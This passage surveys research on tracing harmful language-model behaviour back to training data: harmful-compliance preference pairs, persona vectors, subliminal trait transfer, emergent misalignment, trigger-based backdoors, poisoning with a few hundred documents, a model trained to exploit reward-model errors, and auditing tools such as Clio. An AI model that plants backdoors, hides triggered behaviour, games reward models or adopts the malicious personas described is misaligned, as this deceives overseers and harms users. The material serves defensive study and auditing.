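The behaviour-change vector represents how the model changed, and the datapoint vector represents what one preference pair pushes the model towards. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour-change vectors of 150 prompts that triggered the failure. They then ranked all 378,341 pairs by the cosine similarity of their datapoint vectors to this average.

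The pairs at the top followed a clear pattern in which the user asked for something harmful or explicit, the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. In one pair, the user asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The way the data was produced suggests how this happened. For each prompt, the Allen Institute collected responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o score them. It accepted the highest scorer and picked the rejected response at random from the rest. A lively answer that followed every instruction could evidently outscore a refusal.

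Xiao and Aranguri then repeated the DPO stage after either removing the highest-ranked pairs or swapping their labels so that training favoured the refusal. They did the same with pairs ranked by LESS, pairs ranked by a language model that judged toxicity, and random pairs. The table gives the rate of harmful responses after each change. With the original data, the rate was 7.63%.

| How they ranked the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped | Cost of ranking |
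|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% | none |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% | $320 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% | $500 |
| Activations | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% | $30 |

Removing 30,000 pairs by activation ranking cut the failure by about 63%, and swapping them cut it by 78%. Removing random pairs had little effect, so the ranked pairs did contribute to the failure. But 30,000 pairs are 8% of the dataset, and the other methods achieved most of this reduction with far fewer. Removing 3,000 pairs chosen by the toxicity judge halved the failure. A developer who wants to discard as little data as possible might reasonably prefer the toxicity judge or the gradient-based method.

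Swapping 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate by a third, so not all of the 78% reduction comes from finding the right pairs. Swapping also lowered the model's score on a standard arithmetic test from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever ranking the researchers used. Removing pairs did not weaken the model's arithmetic. Both approaches made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The $30 covers only the ranking. To get the 150 trigger prompts, Xiao and Aranguri had xAI's Grok write 8,000 candidates. They then sampled 100 responses to each candidate from each copy of the model, with and without a formatting instruction, and had another language model grade all 3.2 million responses. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, so its $320 also excludes this work. The judge needed only a short instruction to rate toxicity.

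The largest reduction came from a less selective approach. Xiao and Aranguri identified the four models whose accepted responses were most overrepresented among the worst pairs, and dropped every pair that contained a response from any of them. One version of this lowered the failure rate to 1.17%, an 85% reduction. It also discarded at least 92,000 pairs, about a quarter of the dataset, apparently without harming the trained model's arithmetic.

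The work described so far starts from a known failure. To look for unknown ones, Xiao and Aranguri used clustering, which groups similar items without predefined labels. They computed the similarity between about 350 random user prompts and 350 random training pairs, then grouped prompts and pairs with similar score profiles. In one group, the model was learning to put headings in bold. In another, it was learning to give longer replies to greetings, and in a third, it was starting to comply with harmful requests. They found similar groups when they repeated this with other random samples.

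The paper presents this clustering as how the formatting failure was found. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the version that Aranguri's employer published, says instead that the researchers first noticed the failure in oddly formatted prompts in the LMSYS collection. They don't claim that clustering alone would have found it again. The evidence for the ranking is therefore much stronger than the evidence that clustering can discover failures. Clustering did better on the newer OLMo 3, where it pointed to harmful role-play. On the prompts in that group, the rate of harmful responses rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% after it. However, the sample of 350 pairs is less than 0.1% of the OLMo 2 dataset, so it would usually miss a failure that depends on a few dozen pairs.

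### Screening data for a trait

Activations can also support a prediction before training, as Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, explains how to build one. An automated process starts from a written description of the trait and collects responses that show it and responses that don't. The vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups.

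To screen a dataset, a reviewer computes the projection difference for each example:

projection difference = *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)]

Here *v* is the persona vector, *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response in the training data and *y*′ is the response the model would give before training. The dot is a dot product, which measures how far the activations extend along *v*. The formula subtracts the model's own response because training on a flattering answer changes little if the model would have flattered the user just as much without it. An example with a high score would pull the model towards the trait. The score can catch examples that ordinary content filters miss.

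Kowal and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, connected this score to influence functions. Their Concept Influence method keeps the gradients and the Hessian but replaces the specific answer with a direction such as a persona vector. It estimates which examples make the model's activations extend further along that direction. They showed mathematically that the projection difference is a rough approximation of Concept Influence. The vector filter, an even rougher approximation, leaves out the model's own response and computes only *v* · *a*(*x*, *y*).

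In one example, a model trained on extreme opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, with asides about identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", traced it to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

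Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, each made up half of harmless examples and half of extreme opinions, poor medical advice, insecure code or faulty arithmetic. Training on such narrow material can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. They ranked the examples, retrained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on selected parts, and had a language model score the results for malice from 0 to 100. Concept Influence separated the harmful examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. In the insecure-code dataset, a small share of the examples caused most of the harm, and the harmless ones diluted it. Training on the full dataset produced a score of about 1, but training on only the most influential 10% to 20% produced about 10.

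| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

Concept Influence is no faster than the method it improves on, and these times leave out the time spent inverting the Hessian. The "over 20 times faster" figure in Kowal and colleagues' summary applies only to the vector filter. The projection difference is only about eight times faster, because the model has to generate its own response to every prompt.

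The shortcuts work well when the training data resembles the situation in which the harm appears, as with extreme opinions and malice, but are unreliable when the two differ. When the training data was faulty arithmetic and the trait was malice, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. This failure matters because a human reviewer would not think to look for a connection between wrong sums and malice.

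The vector filter did best on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues trained a model on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, of which roughly 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all of the English conversations raised the malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest raised it to 0.8, and the model followed instructions equally well. The reduction in data is impressive, but it lowered the malice score by only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, in a model that was rarely malicious to begin with.

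### Auditing preference data before training

A persona vector detects only the trait someone chose to look for, but preference data can teach a model many things at once. This is because each label records which response was preferred, not why. If the preferred responses are usually longer, more polite and more willing to answer, training can reinforce all three traits.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) set out to list the reasons people prefer one response to another without guessing them in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a long list of numbers into separate features, many of which match something a person can name, such as a joke or a refusal. Their method identifies which differences between responses a dataset can measure, and which of these differences people preferred. If both responses in every pair are equally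 formal, for example, the labels can't show whether people prefer formal responses.

Movva and colleagues found that a small number of readable features accounted for most of the preference signal across seven datasets. They also found that users of LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. These labels accurately record what the voters wanted, but a model that learns from them may become less safe. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples, they measured a 37% gain in safety with no loss of general performance.

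In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) went further and checked their predictions against a trained model. They studied Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs for the newer OLMo models. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolci's demonstrations. Then they ran a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations as it processed the accepted and rejected responses, and grouped related features.

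To find where training would reward a feature, they sorted the pairs by the topics of their responses, ignoring which response had won. For each group of pairs they calculated:

Δ = average of *u* inside the group − average of *u* outside it

*u* measures how much more often the feature appears in the accepted response than in the rejected one. The subtraction is needed because accepted responses may be longer and so contain more of almost every feature. The researchers kept only results that had the same direction in both halves of the data. They also started with groups of similar prompts and looked for what training would reward in each kind of conversation.

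After DPO, the researchers compared predicted and actual changes in the features. For features across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation (an R² of 0.9). For changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, the R² was 0.58. Goodfire's announcement of the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, mentions only the 0.9. The lower figure is more relevant to rare harms, since a typical group of prompts contained about 0.1% of the data (about 260 pairs). The comparison also used prompts from Dolci, so it doesn't show how well the predictions hold for requests unlike those in the dataset.

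The audit found problems in Dolci that its builders presumably did not intend. Many pairs rewarded answering a dangerous request when the user framed it as fiction. After training, the model was more likely to explain how a character in a thriller might convert a pistol to fire automatically. Training on Dolci raised general test scores but also made the model more likely to answer harmful requests. Goodfire reports the same result for Tulu 3, another open preference dataset, which it used with a 70-billion-parameter model.

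Other findings were narrower. When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the trained model supplied many more links, almost all invented. It also began praising users who sent it nonsensical theories of physics, though its score on general sycophancy tests hardly changed. One group of pairs rewarded detailed stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. Developers would be unlikely to write a test for a behaviour that specific, which is a good reason to read the data.

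Goodfire says it could restore the safeguards while keeping the gains in performance, but only partly reduced the invented links and could not remove the physics flattery. The paper tests four remedies. A developer can delete the offending data, penalise the unwanted feature during training, or add the feature to the model's activations during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn it. The fourth remedy is to add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The model can then learn the behaviour as a response to that instruction, which the developer leaves out after training.

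As a check, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the responses to 5% of the training prompts to mention goblins. The trained model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions, and the remedies sharply reduced this. However, the researchers built their goblin detector from separate examples of text about goblins, so the experiment is good evidence that the remedies can suppress a known problem but much weaker evidence that the method would have found the problem.

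Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it is building the methods into Silico, its product for model developers. Its researchers carried out the Dolci study and co-wrote the OLMo 2 study. But the datasets are public, so anyone can read the pairs and judge whether they are as bad as Goodfire says.

### A blind test with a hidden objective

In most of these studies, the researchers knew roughly what they were looking for. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic removed this advantage in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score responses during training. Some of the training text described such errors, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The finished model behaved in ways that this text described as high-scoring, including ways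 that its training had never rewarded.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. The successful teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The searches could help because the training data still contained the documents describing the errors.

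The result supports giving auditors more access, but it can't isolate the data's contribution because the same three teams also had the weights. The search was probably also easier than a real one, because Anthropic's researchers had taught the objective through documents that stated the errors plainly. The OLMo 2 failure, by contrast, came from thousands of separate preferences that never mention formatting instructions as a way around a refusal.

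### Retraining as the test of cause

A high attribution score means that an example resembles the behaviour in its gradients or activations, which is only a correlation. The example may just share some property, such as length or tone, with the examples that caused the behaviour. Comparing a model before and after training shows that the dataset as a whole changed it, but not which part was responsible. Only retraining on changed data can show that particular examples mattered, and even then the evidence is usually about a group of examples. Xiao and Aranguri's experiment shows that their 30,000 pairs contributed to the failure, but not whether an individual pair did, such as number 96,916, the poem about the public figure.

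Retraining needs a comparison with random removal, because training is somewhat unpredictable. In the OLMo 2 experiments, removing random pairs produced failure rates between 6.67% and 8.18%. The paper's error margins, of up to half a percentage point, reflect only the choice of test prompts, not differences between training runs. The fall from 7.63% to 2.86% is far too large to be explained by differences between runs, but they could well explain a gap of half a percentage point between two ranking methods.

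The compute needed for retraining limits how often anyone can run this kind of test. Xiao and Aranguri had to repeat the whole DPO stage for each changed dataset, which is why they traced one failure thoroughly instead of several. Repeating pretraining takes much more compute. O'Brien and colleagues did so to test the effect of removing the whole subject of weapons biology, not to find the documents behind a failure they had already seen.

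Limited access to training data and earlier copies of models also restricts who can use this method. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive open model whose developer had released both the post-training data and the intermediate copies needed to repeat a training stage. Developers of closed models can run the same experiments on their own systems, but an outside auditor who suspects that a commercial model learned a failure from its preference data can't test this unless the developer provides the data and an earlier copy of the model, or agrees to do the retraining itself.

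## Harmful effects from training data that look harmless

The worst preference pairs in OLMo 2 and Dolci openly rewarded a model for complying with harmful requests. A model could also learn something harmful from a training set as a whole, even if a reviewer read every example and found no reason to object. In other cases, the harmful documents look odd but are so rare that a reviewer is unlikely to open one.

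### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that the student can pick up a trait of the teacher that the text never mentions. They gave a teacher a trait such as a love of owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the results. One student, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and over 60% afterwards.

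Cloud and colleagues filtered the data so that the student model saw only numbers and separators. Students still sometimes became misaligned when trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, meaning one that gave malicious or deceptive answers its developers would not want. This happened even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect depended on the teacher and the student having the same base model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. If the two models start from the same weights, training the student a small step towards the teacher's output on any text also tends to bring it closer to the teacher in other respects. Later work found exceptions. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that altered data kept its effect whichever model had produced it. The effect also survived 11 defences applied to the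 data, including having another model paraphrase every example.

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms. One is that a model can't raise the probability of some tokens without also raising that of unrelated ones, so learning to write certain numbers makes "owl" more likely. Another team traced the effect to the few places where a teacher with the trait would write a different number from a teacher without it. The effect disappeared when they left those places out of training. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of both models, and the transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Meta's Llama. They take this as a sign that the signal depends on details of the weights unrelated to meaning, which would explain why reading the data doesn't help. They also found that the gradients of such data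 correlate with the direction they used to give the teacher its trait, so gradient-based attribution might detect the signal.

Researchers dispute how often this would happen in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect is fragile. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains a small add-on to a model's weights, and the add-on's rank limits how much it can change the model. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. They did not find it in Llama 3.1 at all.

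Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. Nief and co-authors fine-tuned one student to pick up a preference for wolves while it had the standard system prompt for Alibaba's Qwen models. It then named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% with no prompt, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. The most consistent results in the original study came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public, so these findings on open models may not apply there.

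Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) offer a different reading in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Their experiments use teachers that got their trait from a system prompt. They looked for the prompt that would make the original model most likely to produce the dataset:

recovered prompt = the *s* with the lowest average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

Here *x* is a request in the dataset, *y* is the response and *s* is a candidate system prompt. With unlimited data, the average equals a constant plus a measure of how much the model's responses under *s* differ from its responses under the teacher's prompt. That measure is zero only when the two match, so the teacher's prompt would give the lowest average.

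Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the SALVE method first finds a list of numbers that works in place of a prompt. It then has the model put those numbers into words and keeps the wordings that fit the data best. In 18 of 20 trials, the recovered prompt named the teacher's favourite animal. The best existing method did so in 7 trials, and the others in none.

SALVE also identified the trait in datasets from which students had learned nothing. When Hu and colleagues changed how they trained those students, for example by updating only the table that turns tokens into numbers, some picked up the trait. This is evidence that the effect is not purely an artifact of LoRA. It also means that a developer can't assume a dataset is clean just because one student learned nothing strange from it. SALVE was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a direct change to its activations instead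 of a prompt.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Sometimes a reviewer can see what is wrong with each example and still fail to predict the result. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that were not disclosed to the user. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Because the researchers selected the questions, the 20% doesn't estimate how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use. Later work has reproduced the effect in several model families and sizes.

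A security engineer who read the 6,000 answers would have expected the model to write bad code. But the outcome also depended on the request. In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a security class, and a model trained on these examples did not become misaligned. A filter that scanned only the code would have treated the two datasets alike. In another version, the model behaved badly only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, so it would have passed ordinary safety tests.

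In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and other colleagues used data that looked even more harmless. They fine-tuned models on outdated names for bird species. The models then sometimes answered unrelated questions as if they were living in the past, and one described the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. In a more worrying experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 biographical details about Adolf Hitler, each harmless and none enough on its own to identify him, and the model adopted his persona.

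The "inductive backdoors" of the title are even harder to find by reading the training data. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot. Neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour was in the training data, so a search for either would have found nothing. A persona vector for malice might still have given a warning.

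### A few hundred documents

Poisoning means deliberately planting harmful documents in training data. Researchers used to assume that it required a fixed percentage of the data, which made it seem impractical for large models, since even 0.1% of a large corpus is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

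Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the effect by the increase in perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents, the models did not learn the backdoor.

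The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

If ordinary documents in the corpus averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million of them, and roughly one document in a million would be poisoned. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A random sample of a million documents, the size that Mendu and colleagues drew from each web collection, would have a 38% chance of containing none. If 250 poisoned documents were also enough in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, one document in 40 million would be poisoned.

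Running a classifier on every document avoids the sampling problem, but a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would catch 225 of the 250 documents and wrongly flag about 260,000 others. The gibberish in this study would probably stand out among the flagged documents, but documents that taught a subtler behaviour might not.

Souly and co-authors found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They planted examples that taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended almost entirely on how many of these examples the model saw, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

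Anthropic cautions in its account of the study that producing gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into a developer's corpus, not producing enough of them.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive post-training, and later results differ. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that behaviour planted in pretraining survived clean post-training, grew stronger as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and did not show up in ordinary capability tests. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), where the planted text made models favour one named entity over another, larger models kept less of the effect after instruction tuning. The smallest,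 with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of it, and those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. The difference may arise because the second effect has no trigger, so the preference appears in ordinary answers, where post-training may weaken it. Post-training has little chance to correct a behaviour that its examples never trigger.

### Auditing the trained model

When reading the data can't settle the question, a reviewer can examine the trained model. How well this works depends on what else the reviewer has. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) takes the position of a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and can therefore see everything. Parekh (2026) designed *CANARY* for someone who has a fine-tuned model and its trusted base model, but no examples labelled as harmful. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026)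 built *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of about 800 poisoned models, for an auditor who has only a model's weights and an idea of what behaviour to worry about.

| Study | What the auditor can examine | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egler and colleagues | The dataset, and the model before and after fine-tuning | 56.2% of audits of harmful models | 1% of audits of harmless models |
| Parekh | Activations of the base model and the fine-tuned model | Every contaminated case at 1% contamination, in one small model | Under 2.5%, by choice of threshold |
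| Hughes and colleagues | The weights of one model | Planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings | No single rate; very high in some models |

Egler and colleagues used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor. It could read training examples, question both copies of the model, run a test of harmful requests and write code before giving a risk score from 0 to 10. The team prepared eight harmful fine-tunes, including versions of subliminal learning and emergent misalignment, and five harmless ones. Every example in the harmful sets looked innocent enough to pass a content filter.

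At the same false-alarm rate, an auditor that could only read the data detected 23.1%, and one that could only run the standard test of harmful requests detected 19.4%. The auditor with the full set of tools did better because it could form a suspicion from the data and then test it on the model. Some of the models gave harmful answers only when the request included a particular phrase or used a code, so a standard test would miss them.

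The 56.2% figure is fragile because each set of tools got only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate amounts to one false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, detection fell to 6.2% with all the tools, while a smaller set reached 45.3%. Egler and co-authors attribute some of the errors to harmless fine-tunes that had accidentally weakened a model's safeguards, in which case the auditor was partly right.

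Even if the auditor's false-positive rate were reliably 1%, only about 5% of its flags would be real at a large provider where one fine-tuning job in 1,000 was harmful. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for a method that tries to identify the task a model was poisoned on. At a threshold strict enough that it flagged none of a group of 30 clean models, the method identified the right task for 27 poisoned models but still flagged one clean model in a group of 48. With a looser threshold, it identified the right task for as many as 72 poisoned models but flagged more clean ones.

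CANARY can detect harmful training data even when the fine-tuned model doesn't misbehave. Parekh gives both models the same 10 to 30 prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and uses a sparse autoencoder to remove differences in style. The size of the remaining difference is the score. He tested CANARY on models fine-tuned on medical advice, some of it harmful, and measured AUROC, the chance that a contaminated case scores higher than a clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, CANARY reached a perfect AUROC of 1.000 when just 1% of the examples were harmful. A method that looked for harm in generated text detected nothing until the share reached 7.5%. CANARY's AUROC was about 0.5 when the training only changed the model's persona in a harmless way, so it wasn't just detecting that a model had been fine-tuned.

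Parekh's abstract reports the perfect score at 1% for four model architectures, but his detailed results at that level cover only the Qwen model. He tested the other three at 5% or 10%, and one scored only about 0.82. The false-alarm figure follows from his threshold, two standard deviations above the average clean score, and depends on clean scores following a bell curve. The advice was also openly harmful, so the experiment shows that CANARY can detect a small amount of bad data, but not that it can detect data that looks innocent.

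It was weakest against fine-tuning with a rank-4 LoRA adapter, which lowered the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh argues that such a small adapter also limits how much lasting harm an attacker can do. The work on subliminal learning gives a reason to doubt this. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a rank-4 adapter was enough to make a larger Qwen model name the wolf in 95.7% of its answers.

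Both approaches need a clean copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which someone who downloads a model from the internet may not have. ToxScreen represents this situation with models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues poisoned them to drop refusals, label dangerous requests as safe, or turn negative in general or about a named person, and the auditor has to find the trigger.

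The simplest method worked best. Hughes and co-authors took about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, inserted each into about 150 prompts, and ranked these candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it, and instead found strings that break any model's safeguards. But the researchers had included the trigger in their list of candidates, and a real auditor can't be sure that their own list contains it, particularly if it is a phrase of several words. The poisoned examples also made up 10% of the fine-tuning data in most of the models, a far larger share than in the 250-document study.

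False alarms were the other difficulty. In one poisoned Llama model, the typical random token led the model to comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's top ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. A high score shows that a behaviour is easy to provoke but doesn't prove that someone planted it, although an auditor might reasonably reject such a model anyway. Hughes and colleagues could remove most false candidates with a second measurement, which tracks how each token changes the link between a model's weights and the behaviour.

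The models that turned negative about a named person did so whenever a conversation was about that person, without any inserted trigger word. An auditor who didn't already suspect the name would have no reason to test it. Hughes and colleagues expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on a model recognising its situation, which no list of tokens can cover.

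## Grouping conversations and outputs to find recurring failures

Records of real conversations may show failures that nobody predicted, but a large developer's models have millions of conversations a day, and users often discuss private matters in them. Software can group similar conversations so that people only have to look at the groups.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) describes Anthropic's system of the same name for grouping conversations. Others had already used the same basic steps on general collections of text, and Clio applied them to millions of conversations with a major AI assistant.

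### From conversations to named groups

Clio starts with a sample of conversations, usually a random one, and processes it in six steps.

1. A small language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of one aspect of it, usually what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Another model turns each description into an embedding.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups, often thousands of them.
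4. A larger language model reads a sample of the descriptions in each group and writes a title and a summary.
5. The larger model arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with a few dozen broad categories at the top.
6. A reviewer explores the hierarchy as a tree or a map, and can colour the groups by language, growth or the share of requests that the model refused.

In one conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chats, a user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model. Clio put the conversation in a group about technical guidance on language models, which belonged to a larger group about machine learning. The top category was "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", which is too broad to help a reviewer much.

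To run k-means, an analyst chooses a number of groups, *k*. The algorithm places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. This reduces the total squared distance between embeddings and centres:

total = Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ‖²

Here *x*ᵢ is the embedding of description *i*, and *μ*ᵢ is the group centre nearest to it. Every conversation goes into a group, even if it fits poorly. Tamkin and colleagues note that kinds of conversation overlap, so the borders between groups are partly arbitrary.

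They estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for the descriptions. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would pay about $49,000 a day. The estimate assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation, so coding agents' long transcripts would cost much more to process.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that Anthropic still uses Clio, now under the name "Anthropic Insights". In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot in which outside researchers used the system to study how people use Claude. Several other AI providers have built similar systems, and researchers have used such tools to study education, the economy and health.

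### How accurately Clio sorts

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 conversations that they had Claude write on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio grouped the conversations without being given their topics, then matched each group to one of the 20. It placed 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language.

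Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics, perhaps partly because Claude was reluctant to write or describe such material. Some of the topics also overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

These results are good for broad categories, but they are weak evidence of how well Clio finds unusual failures. Each of the 20 ordinary topics had nearly 1,000 conversations, so the test contained nothing rare. Clio also had the list of correct topics for the final matching. When it created its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in a group about "complex topics" and technology problems.

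Anthropic's reviewers also checked 200 descriptions by hand and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several subjects, where the description left out some of the user's requests. The model tended to keep the more harmful requests, which is preferable for a safety review. Among groups of conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, the most common problem was a title that described the kind of harm too generically.

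### Abuse that no single conversation reveals

Clio has been most useful for finding misuse that looks harmless when conversations are read one at a time. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Another group contained sexual role-play from many accounts that all used the same complicated prompt. A third investigation found accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations used formats that a search for matching text would have missed.

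Anthropic also runs Clio when it thinks surprises are likely. It did so in October 2024, after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and again before that year's US elections. For the elections, a model first picked out conversations about US politics and voting, and Clio grouped only those. Most of the activity Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

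Grouping can also show where other safeguards fail. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5. They then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The disagreements were more informative than the correlation. The classifiers wrongly flagged job-application advice, programming questions related to security, and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 60% of a group about writing uncensored novels with extreme sex and violence, and 31% of a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

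The 60% and 31% don't measure recall, because a group's title doesn't prove that every conversation in it broke the rules. Claude may also have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed. The comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal a harm that both the model and the classifiers miss.

### Grouping by error instead of topic

Clio usually groups conversations by what the user wanted. Conversations in which a coding assistant falsely claims to have run tests will therefore be scattered among groups about websites, databases and games, and probably none of the group titles will mention the false claim. An analyst can change the instructions in the first step so that the descriptions cover the model's behaviour instead. Other researchers have designed methods specifically for grouping failures.

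*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates questions with verifiable answers and collects the ones a model gets wrong. A second model describes each error. *PROBELLM* embeds the question and description together, because embedding the question alone would group failures by subject and mix different kinds of mistakes. The HDBSCAN clustering algorithm then looks for regions where many embeddings lie close together.

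A language model names each group after reading a few typical failures from the group's centre and some from its edge. Huang and colleagues pair each failure at the edge with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. For example, if a model miscounts days only in leap years, a nearly identical question about an ordinary year would show that the problem isn't with dates in general. The method needs a verified answer to every question, so it is better suited to finding arithmetic errors than flattery or bad advice.

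*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail them and gives little weight to their wording. Across 1,253 difficult tasks and 18 models, tasks that the same models failed tended to end up together. Most of the 25 groups combined tasks from different tests, such as knowledge questions with programming exercises. A method that compares only the text of the tasks would probably not group these together.

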